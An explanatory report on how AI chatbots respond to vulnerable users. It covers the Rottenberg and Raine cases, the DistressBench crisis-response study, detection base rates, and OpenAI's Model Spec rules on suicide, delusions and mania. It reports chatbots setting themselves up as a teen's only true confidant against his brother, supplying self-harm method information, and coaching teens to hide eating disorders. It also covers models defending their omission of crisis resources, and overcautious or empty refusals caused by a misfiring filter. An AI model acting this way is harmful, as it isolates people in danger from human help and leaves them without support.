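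Sophie Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have revealed more of her distress to the people around her and might still be alive. In a New York Times essay reposted on Up@dawn 2.0 as *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Reiley wrote that the chatbot didn't kill Sophie but that AI "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". The chat log shows that Sophie confided in ChatGPT while hiding her thoughts from everyone else, but not whether she would otherwise have told someone.

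OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with input from mental health experts. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian student, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). According to the encyclopaedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents.

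Court records include an exchange relevant to the last allegation, in which Adam wrote that ChatGPT knew more about him than his brother did. ChatGPT replied, as quoted by PolitiFact, that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Adam hadn't asked ChatGPT to keep a secret in that message, but the reply made confiding in his brother seem less worthwhile.

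OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a November 2025 filing in which the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can tell a user to seek help a hundred times and, in between, present itself as the only friend who really understands them. If OpenAI's count is right, it also suggests that repeating a referral may achieve little.

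The case is still in progress. In early 2026 a judge coordinated it with twelve others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen such suits by July, and that lawyers told the court to expect at least 50. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix analyse these suits in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

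### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Tests from 2025 found that many chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University sent messages that showed increasing suicide risk to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. They rated each chatbot adequate, marginal or inadequate, and none was adequate (Scienceline, 2026). In another study, general assistants failed to refer simulated teenagers to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse (Science News, *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*).

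Nix reported in TIME in October 2026, in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The article appears to be based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI.

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in almost all the others. Each conversation has about ten criteria for a good final reply, such as naming a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of these criteria. Clinicians rewrote nearly 90% of the drafts, added many criteria of their own, and weighted each criterion from 1 to 20. If a conversation's criteria totalled 40 points, a reply that met criteria worth 35 would score 88%.

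Rein and colleagues ran 25 models from ten developers on every conversation three times. Three language models graded the replies by majority vote. On a sample that three clinicians also graded, this panel agreed with the individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, though the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria.

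| Part of the reply | Median model | Best model on this part |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directing the user to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer scores matter less than they seem to, because the software that drafted the criteria required a disclaimer in every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have asked for one. In the other rows, models are better at avoiding bad sentences than at doing something useful. A typical reply is kind and harmless but does little to calm the situation.

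The most widely quoted result is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, takes this to mean the models gave no hotline, which greatly overstates the problem. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses. In 94.5%, the model had offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Together, the two results mean that models offered no route at all in about 2% of the crises they fully recognised. In about 6%, the final reply offered none. More often, the guidance was too general or left out a step the clinician wanted.

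These failures still matter, particularly because models did not respond better as the danger became more immediate. They scored 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting. The models also varied widely. The strongest model missed a criterion for directing the user to help in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6% of those it recognised, though the weakest recognised far fewer crises. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) likewise conclude that safety engineering matters for crisis responses, not just a model's size or whether it is open.

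Little of the shortfall is due to a lack of ability. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, alongside a reply that met it, without revealing the criterion. The models usually preferred their own reply, but once they saw the criterion, they could normally pick out the reply that met it. When asked to justify their choices, they often argued that leaving out the resource had been right.

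Longer replies tended to score higher in Rein and colleagues' evaluation because they have room to meet more criteria. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models overall, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Reiley thinks her daughter ignored ChatGPT's advice partly because it came as a long list of bullet points. A frightened person may be helped more by one phone number and one question than by two pages of excellent advice. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply, and they don't claim that the scores predict what would happen to real users.

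### When an early disclosure fades

The user's side of these test conversations was short. In a longer conversation, an assistant may respond well to a disclosure and later act as if the user had never made it.

Suppose a man writes on Friday evening that he has lost his rent money betting on football and wants to stop. The assistant answers kindly and suggests a helpline. He then asks for a budget and a recipe, and they discuss his team's injuries at length. On Saturday, in the same conversation, he asks which of that afternoon's matches is the best value at the current odds. The question would be harmless coming from most football fans, but a well-informed answer could lead this man to lose another month's rent.

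A model generates each reply from the text of the conversation, and his disclosure is now a small part of that text. Fifteen words make up 5% of a 300-word conversation but only 0.1% of a 15,000-word one. A model can still pick out one important sentence from a long text, but the recent messages are all about football, and the next reply will tend to continue the pattern of the assistant's cheerful answers. If the conversation grows longer than the model can process, the product has to cut or summarise the oldest part, and the disclosure may disappear. It may also be missing from a new conversation, unless the product has a memory feature that saved it.

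Some evidence supports this fading, though mostly for other conditions. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that models often replied appropriately in brief exchanges, but that in longer conversations their safeguards weakened and they missed earlier clues. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Models in DistressBench scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on those with one. Rein and colleagues don't attribute this gap to fading, because the longer conversations may have been harder. They tried to measure how replies changed from turn to turn but gave up when clinicians' ratings of individual turns barely agreed.

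Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for betting advice to people who have disclosed a gambling problem. Common Sense Media's list of common conditions doesn't include problem gambling, and the largest crisis tests focus mainly on suicide.

Extreme dieting poses the same problem. A user who mentioned a history of anorexia an hour ago may ask for a stricter meal plan, and a compliant assistant will produce a well-organised one. Fortune (2025) described a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT told researchers posing as 13-year-olds how to conceal an eating disorder. Such advice also helps a child hide the illness from parents who might get them treatment.

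A year later, researchers at Northeastern University found that companies had strengthened their safeguards for suicide but not for most other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder (*For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*). With very little prompting, eight popular chatbots gave detailed information that the researchers considered dangerous. In their tests, the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed on 81% of sensitive questions. The researchers were trying to get such answers, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of them. The year before, Common Sense Media (2025) had similarly reported that chatbots responded better to suicidal thoughts but missed warning signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

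Specialised bots can be worse. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a survey of reported harms, describes dozens of characters on Character.AI that posed as weight-loss coaches or recovery guides, promoted starvation diets and warned teenagers against seeking professional help. These bots promoted eating disorders unprompted, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a general assistant would comply with a user's request.

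### Refusing the person along with the request

A developer could avoid most of these failures by having the assistant refuse to discuss suicide at all. But someone disclosing suicidal thoughts for the first time may conclude from a refusal that the subject is too shameful to raise, or turn to a less careful product. Rein and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help.

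Some refusals are little more than a standard message. PsyPost reported that in a 2025 test by McBain and colleagues, chatbots that declined to answer usually told the user to contact a friend, a professional or a hotline, and that ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number. Mehrotra, a researcher quoted by Fortune, said chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person".

Not replying at all is even worse. One model in DistressBench, as its provider served it, returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues believe that a safety filter was reacting to the wrong signal. A test that checked only for harmful content would have counted every empty reply as safe.

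The Raines' complaint, by contrast, objects that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government. Ending the conversation with Adam would have stopped any harmful replies that followed, but it might also have left him alone at a dangerous moment. Nobody can know which effect would have mattered more.

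An assistant can refuse a request and keep talking to the person. It should never supply information about methods, however often someone asks. Rottenberg's log shows why it must refuse the third request as well as the first.

### What clinicians recommend

Whiteside told NPR that if she knew someone was suicidal, she would talk about the suicidal thoughts first. She would ask what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it, to help identify what triggers them. She would also explore why the person didn't want to tell anyone, explain that many people in the same situation had eventually found someone to trust, and help them work out what to say. Reiley adds that a good therapist would have assessed her daughter's suicide risk and challenged her daughter's harsh judgements of herself.

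If a user asks for a farewell note, an assistant following this advice might reply, "I won't write that note, but I'm glad you told me, and I'd like to keep talking. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight? If you might act on it, please call or text 988 now, or wake someone in the house. You said your therapist doesn't know. What makes it hard to tell her? If saying it aloud feels impossible, we could write her two sentences together for you to send."

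In this reply, the assistant refuses the task but continues the conversation and asks directly about the danger. It offers two immediate steps, where ChatGPT gave Rottenberg six, and uses its writing skill to help the user tell someone. An assistant should give a crisis line number that works where the user lives, since 988 doesn't work in London. The reply follows Whiteside's advice, but no trial seems to have shown that such replies make people more likely to get help.

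A chatbot can't carry out the last step of that advice. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line has pointed out that it is unclear who follows through on a chatbot's referral and whether the handoff works.

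In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact. A user names a contact, who has to agree to the role. If ChatGPT detects a conversation about suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to them first. A small team of trained staff then reviews the situation. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason but no transcript.

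Wilcox calls this a small step in the right direction. A user can avoid it by switching accounts, and someone whose chosen contact declines may feel even more alone. The feature would have helped Rottenberg only if she had been willing to name someone in advance, and she was hiding her thoughts from everyone she knew.

Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation, but the number of people involved makes this difficult. NPR estimates that 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on OpenAI's 2025 rate and 900 million weekly users. Spending half an hour with each would take 675,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for nearly 17,000 counsellors, before allowing for night shifts and dozens of languages.

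## How can an assistant tell that a user is vulnerable?

In a text chat, an assistant has to judge a user's condition from what the user has typed and what the company's software adds, without seeing a face or hearing a voice. Serious conditions are also rare, so even an accurate detector will be wrong about many of the people it flags. That makes mild responses, such as a question or a helpline number, much easier to justify than drastic ones.

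### What the model receives and what the product records

A language model works from the text that the product gives it, usually the company's instructions and the current conversation, and sometimes notes saved from earlier conversations. The product can store much more, such as when a person logs in and what else they have asked.

| Evidence | What the model receives | What the surrounding product has |
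|---|---|---|
| A single message | The full text | The full text |
| The course of a conversation | The full text, unless the conversation has grown too long | The full text |
| Repetition across conversations | Nothing, unless the product supplies saved notes | Every stored conversation |
| A stated diagnosis | The statement, if the user made it in this chat or the product saved it | The statement, in whichever stored chat the user made it |
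| Time of day | Nothing, unless the product passes it on | The time of every message |
| Estimated age | Nothing, unless the product passes it on | An estimate based on how the person uses the account |

An assistant can tell from a single message that a user is vulnerable when the user writes plainly that they want to die. Anthropic reported that three Claude models from late 2025 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, two of those models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, scored 86% and 78%. These tests score the whole reply, so they don't measure detection separately, and the longer conversations may have been harder in other ways.

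Earlier messages can change the meaning of a later one. For example, someone might mention losing their job and then ask a factual question that bears on suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect messages like these. In the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. The post doesn't give a starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

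A compulsive pattern may not be visible in any single chat. Suppose the man with the swollen lymph node had opened a new chat for each of his six questions. Each chat would contain one sensible question from a worried person, and a careful medical answer would be the right reply. Only the product's records would show that he had asked about the same lump six times between ten at night and one in the morning.

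OpenAI carries some evidence between chats through safety summaries, which are short notes a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. But the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the man's six chats would produce none. OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biology and cyber safety, but doesn't mention compulsive patterns.

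A stated diagnosis describes a person's history better than their present state. Many people with OCD have never been diagnosed, and some people without it say "I'm so OCD" about a tidy desk. A diagnosis is most useful for interpreting other signs. Three hours of sleep a night for a week usually means a deadline or a new baby, but in someone with bipolar disorder it may be the start of a manic episode.

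The time at which a user writes is weak evidence of vulnerability by itself, because nurses and new parents are also awake at four in the morning. A change of habit is stronger evidence, such as when someone who has always written during office hours starts writing all night.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a condition affects 150 of every 100,000 users, the rate OpenAI estimated for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that catches 90% of cases finds 135 and misses 15. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, it adds about 999 false flags. Only about 12% of its 1,134 flags are then correct.

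This detector is good by ordinary standards, but most of its flags are wrong because people without the condition outnumber people with it by more than 600 to one. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people without the condition, there would be about 100 false flags, and 57% of all flags would be right.

A developer can usually reduce false flags by requiring clearer evidence, but the detector will then miss more vulnerable users. The stricter detector in the third row below catches only 60% of them, missing four times as many as the first detector, and about half of its flags are still false.

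| Detector | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 135 | 15 | 999 | 12% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 135 | 15 | 100 | 57% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 60 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent checks, each like the first row | 122 | 28 | 10 | 92% |

The last row shows the effect of putting everyone flagged by the first detector through a second check of the same quality. If the two made their mistakes independently, 92% of the remaining flags would be right. Two programs reading the same message wouldn't be independent, since both could misread the same dark joke. But an assistant can get evidence that wasn't in the original message by asking the user. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is a normal question for a clinician to ask.

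### Matching the response to the evidence

The first detector makes about seven wrong flags for each right one. A response to its flags is worthwhile only if it helps a person in danger more than seven times as much as it harms someone who isn't. Showing a helpline number easily meets this standard, because a novelist writing a death scene can ignore it in a second. A police visit is much harder to justify, because it could frighten or endanger seven people for each one it was meant for, and it might not help that person.

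Having only a normal mode and a crisis mode therefore works badly. If the threshold for crisis mode is low, the assistant treats about a thousand people as patients to reach 135, and if it is high, many people in danger get the ordinary assistant. An assistant can instead match its response to the strength of the evidence. It can take small steps on weak evidence, such as asking how someone is or leaving out another list of symptoms to check, take larger steps on stronger evidence, and involve another person only when the evidence is very strong.

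Whether an assistant should withhold information depends on the request as well as the person. A 12% chance of suicidal intent is ample reason to withhold information about suicide methods, but not a soup recipe.

Correctly recognizing that a user is vulnerable doesn't settle how the assistant should respond. When clinicians judged model replies for OpenAI in 2025, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

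### Banners, routing and reminders

On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. When it finds them, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or local resources. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services, supplies listings for more than 170 countries. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide. This is reasonable for a banner, since some people may describe their own situation as fiction, but it would be a poor rule for alerting families.

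OpenAI also uses a real-time router to move sensitive conversations to safer models, according to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The user can get a more careful reply without being told that they seem unwell. But for people who are attached to a particular model, a sudden change of manner just after a painful disclosure could feel like a rejection.

An assistant can use session length to decide when to suggest a break, without judging the user's mental state. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a repost of a New York Times investigation, traces the idea to a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to pause, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The suggestion was not taken up for months, until reports emerged of how badly some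 users had been affected. A reminder would have been a very weak intervention for someone as absorbed as Allan Brooks, but it would hardly have inconvenienced other users.

### Estimating age

Companies go furthest in trying to infer a user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its system uses, including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how their use changes over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. When the user's age is uncertain, the system applies the more protective settings. Adults who are placed in the teenage version can leave it by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

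ChatGPT's age-detection system sometimes mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. In March 2026 the news site The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age weekly users, so at that rate it would treat about 12 million of them as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and worried that proving their age would invade their privacy. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or document users submit as proof of age, and that Persona, which checks them, deletes them within seven days.

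Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s on Claude.ai. Its classifiers flag users who say in conversation that they are under 18, and Anthropic disables the account if a review confirms this. It is also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

An adult can correct a wrong guess about their age with a passport, but no document can show that someone isn't suicidal. Being cautious is also easier with age. Treating an adult as 17 mostly means blocking some content, whereas treating every uncertain case as a mental health crisis would make an assistant intrusive and much less useful.

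Alerts to parents combine distress detection with age estimation. If a parent has linked their account to their child's, OpenAI can notify them of signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that found these alerts had failed. The same week, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the teenage version had failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it. A family that relies on alerts may assume their child is fine when none arrives, so a missed case can do more harm than having no alerts.

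### What happens after a flag

OpenAI handles danger to the user and danger to others differently. After staff review a flag for self-harm, OpenAI may notify the user's Trusted Contact. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it strives to complete these reviews in under an hour, which can still be a long time in a suicidal crisis. OpenAI also acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

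OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt someone else. The reviewers can ban accounts, and can contact the police if they see an immediate risk of serious physical harm.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who couldn't keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages. One former reviewer, whom the article calls Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

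The base rate explains much of this backlog. Even the detector with a false-flag rate of 0.1% would produce about 2.3 million flags among a billion users. Reading them at five minutes each would take almost 200,000 hours, or a week's work for about 4,900 full-time reviewers. The less precise detector would produce nearly five times as many flags.

OpenAI has publicly responded to criticism of its safeguards by saying that it keeps improving them. When Laura Reiley criticised the company in October 2026, it said that it was continuing to work with clinicians to identify distress and direct users to real-world help. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI relies on expert guidance, but that experts are unsure how best to handle these crises (Giacomazzo, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*). The disagreement among OpenAI's own clinicians partly supports Altman's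 point. But his point doesn't answer the complaint about delay, because reviewers who reach a message too late can't help, however good their guidance is.

OpenAI's one-hour target and the Pulitzer Center's account may both be accurate, because it could quickly review the few cases that might lead to a notification while many more flagged messages wait.

### The costs of looking

Detecting vulnerability means that software, and sometimes a stranger, examines things a user may have told nobody else. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that staff might read conversations about harming others and pass them to the authorities, which heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* presented as a revelation about privacy. An automatic scan adds fairly little intrusion, because the assistant has to process the message anyway to reply. A human reader adds more, and so does a lasting record that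 the user seemed suicidal. OpenAI's graders gave its safety summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of those records probably contain mistakes.

Companies may also use stored conversations for purposes unrelated to safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) found that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive and personal ones, to help improve OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the company anonymises the chats but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Governments can also request conversations, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. That is few for a service with a billion users, but the possibility of a request matters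 to someone whose account of a breakdown could affect a custody case.

Stigma is a subtler harm. If a woman mentions her bipolar disorder once and the assistant then questions every large purchase, she loses some of the ordinary help other users get and may reasonably conclude that she should not have mentioned it.

The harm of a mistaken alert depends heavily on who receives it. If a teenager is distressed because of a parent, that parent could learn from a notification that the child has been talking. Police who arrive unannounced could terrify someone who already believes people are watching them. Trusted Contact avoids some of these dangers because the user chooses who receives the alert and the message contains no transcript.

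Monitoring may also teach people to hide their distress. If Sophie Rottenberg had expected ChatGPT to alert someone, she might have said nothing or chosen a different product. No study seems to have measured how often this happens. But if half of the 150 people in the earlier example stopped writing about their condition, the first detector would catch about 68 people instead of 135, and only 6% of its flags would be correct.

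Users are most likely to hide signs of vulnerability when being flagged leads to something they fear, such as a police visit. They have little reason to hide them if a flag only displays a banner.

### The costs of missing someone

The detector that catches 90% still misses 15 people in every 100,000, or 150,000 in a billion. If the assistant doesn't notice that someone is planning suicide, it may competently help them write a farewell letter. Recognizing the risk may not be enough to save them either. Adam Raine died by suicide even though, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had repeatedly referred him to help.

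The recent case that most challenges a policy of restraint involves violence against others. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The company decided not to, and the user later carried out a mass shooting. The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, because many people describe gun violence to a chatbot for a novel or a game. But the software had detected the messages, and employees who read them had recognised the danger. Better detection therefore wouldn't have changed the result, though a lower threshold for calling the police might have.

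Developers can estimate how many of their flags are wrong by having reviewers check a sample. Counting the users they missed is much harder, because nobody flagged those conversations for review. Reiley has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the chats of users who have died. Those chats could show which signs came first and how long before the death an assistant might have noticed them. But those users can no longer consent, and their chats may hold things they had chosen to keep from their families.

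## What do today's specifications and laws require?

When an assistant recognises that a user may be vulnerable, its response depends largely on the rules its developer trained it to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules about suicide, delusions and unhealthy attachment, and laws in California and New York require some chatbots to refer users in crisis to help. Compulsive patterns, such as reassurance seeking, get much less attention. OpenAI's instruction never to quit a conversation about mental health protects people in a crisis but could make reassurance seeking worse.

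### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI expanded its rules about vulnerable users in October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued the company. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe announcing additions about users' well-being, their ties to people offline and the way models should read complicated instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from an earlier version of the Model Spec, "Do not encourage self-harm". The October version extended that rule to delusions and mania.

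In the October text, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Who or what can override it | Rules that matter for vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania; respect real-world ties |
| System | OpenAI, through its own messages to the model | Different rules for different users, for example by age |
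| Developer | OpenAI, or the business that builds a product on the model | Give medical, legal and financial information without definitive professional advice |
| User | Any of these, or the user, by explicit instruction | Support users in mental health discussions; don't be sycophantic |
| Guideline | Context alone | Point out when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals |

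A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A user-level rule is a little stronger and applies until someone explicitly overrides it.

The levels therefore determine which protections a vulnerable user can switch off. Sophie Rottenberg, who died before this version existed, used a prompt that told ChatGPT not to refer her to outside help. Under the 2025 rules, such a prompt could stop the model from gently suggesting therapy, because that is only a user-level default, but not from urging a user in imminent danger to get immediate help, because that is a root-level duty.

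The rule against sycophancy is also only a user-level default. OpenAI wants the model to be a "firm sounding board", but users can explicitly ask for nothing except praise. That is harmless for a nervous poet, but if the user is in a manic episode, the root rule should override the request, provided the model recognises the mania. OpenAI also commits that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override any rule ranked above a guideline, so the model shouldn't start flattering someone merely because they seem to enjoy it.

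If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Inaction is sensible when the action would be deleting files, but a suicidal person may be worse off with no answer than with an imperfect one.

### Rope and flights to Iceland

The root rule on self-harm also applies when the user never mentions suicide but the context strongly suggests a credible risk. In OpenAI's example, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. In the approved reply, the assistant expresses concern and points the user to a professional or a helpline. In the rejected reply, it says it is sorry about the job and then recommends hardware stores. GPT-4o made the same mistake in Moore and colleagues' test.

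Refusing to name a shop does little by itself, since anyone can find rope, so any benefit comes from what the assistant does instead. The part of the approved reply that OpenAI prints doesn't ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. Someone who can't pay the rent may be moving out and need rope to tie a mattress to a car. A direct question would clear up that misunderstanding in one message, and would also be a better way to start a conversation with someone in danger.

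For delusions, the model should affirm what the user feels without affirming or escalating the belief. OpenAI illustrates this with two versions of one case. In the first, a user writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts, but doesn't seem upset. The approved reply suggests that minds can find patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. In the second, the user is becoming stressed and wants help listing reasons why the newscasters might be targeting them. The approved reply declines to give reasons, explains that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, recommends talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and gives a crisis number.

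OpenAI grades the gentler reply as having "minor issues" if the model gives it to the distressed user. This is a small example of a specification that depends on context, because the belief is the same in both cases and only the user's condition differs. But the gentler reply opens by telling the user that they seem to have noticed a strong link between their thoughts and the broadcast, which someone who already half believes it could easily take as agreement. By contrast, OpenAI's sample reply about thought-stealing aircraft denied the belief outright.

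The example for mania concerns compliance. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels incredible and closer to universal truths, and wants the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots". The approved reply acknowledges the user's energy, points out the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, and encourages the user to rest and talk to someone, but doesn't search for flights. The rejected reply cheers the user on and lists flights.

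Here, delay is probably the most useful thing an assistant can offer, since the user may feel differently after a night's sleep. But the assistant can only delay its own help, and the user could find a flight elsewhere in a minute. Tone is therefore important, because if the reply sounds like a diagnosis, the user may close the conversation and book the trip.

### Staying in the conversation

Under OpenAI's section on mental health, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid judgement and help the user explore what they are going through. It should not diagnose, recommend specific treatments, give unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know how the user feels. It also "should never change or quit the conversation". In one rejected reply to a suicidal user, the assistant says it doesn't feel comfortable with the subject and suggests a different one. In another, it recommends a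 therapist in its first sentence, before showing any sympathy.

This rule works well for a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, because it prevents refusals that can leave someone feeling rejected. The model is supposed to keep talking and encourage the user to contact others. In a separate example, about a stranger outside a user's home, OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says it is calling the police.

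The same rule works badly for compulsive reassurance seeking. Whoever answered the man with the swollen lymph node at one in the morning needed to change the subject from the lump. An assistant could do that kindly and stay available for other things, but a model that followed the rule literally would keep discussing the lump for as long as he did.

The warning against unrealistic reassurance doesn't solve this problem either, because the man's answers were realistic. OpenAI's honesty rule has the same gap. If a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model can't promise that she will, because that would be a lie told to reduce his anxiety. But if he asked whether a passing thought made him a bad person, the model could honestly say no, and could say it again when he asked ten minutes later.

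The example for disordered eating also has shortcomings. A user who hates being fat asks how to starve without anyone noticing. The approved reply validates the feelings, calls starvation unhealthy and unsustainable, and offers other ways "to get to what you want". If the user wants to be dangerously thin, those ways may also be harmful. The reply criticises hiding the problem, but doesn't ask whom the user is hiding it from or why.

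### Ties to other people

OpenAI put its main rule about warmth at root level. The assistant may not engage the user in a relationship that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. It also may not initiate flirtation or undue familiarity.

In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings. The approved reply calls closeness natural and says the feelings are fine if they don't cause the user to withdraw from other people. The rejected reply claims a special connection and tells the user, "I see you like they never could". ChatGPT had written something very similar to Adam Raine about his brother. That message would have violated this rule even if every other reply had told him to seek help.

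The rule covers what the assistant says, and how often or how long someone uses the assistant matters only if the model knows. When a lonely user writes in the evening, the approved reply offers to talk about whatever is on their mind. The same reply would be acceptable on each of the next hundred evenings, even if the user has stopped calling anyone else by then. Because the rule uses the word "initiate", a model that merely accepts intimacy the user supplies has to judge whether the relationship has begun to displace others, which it can rarely observe.

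### Stricter rules for teenagers

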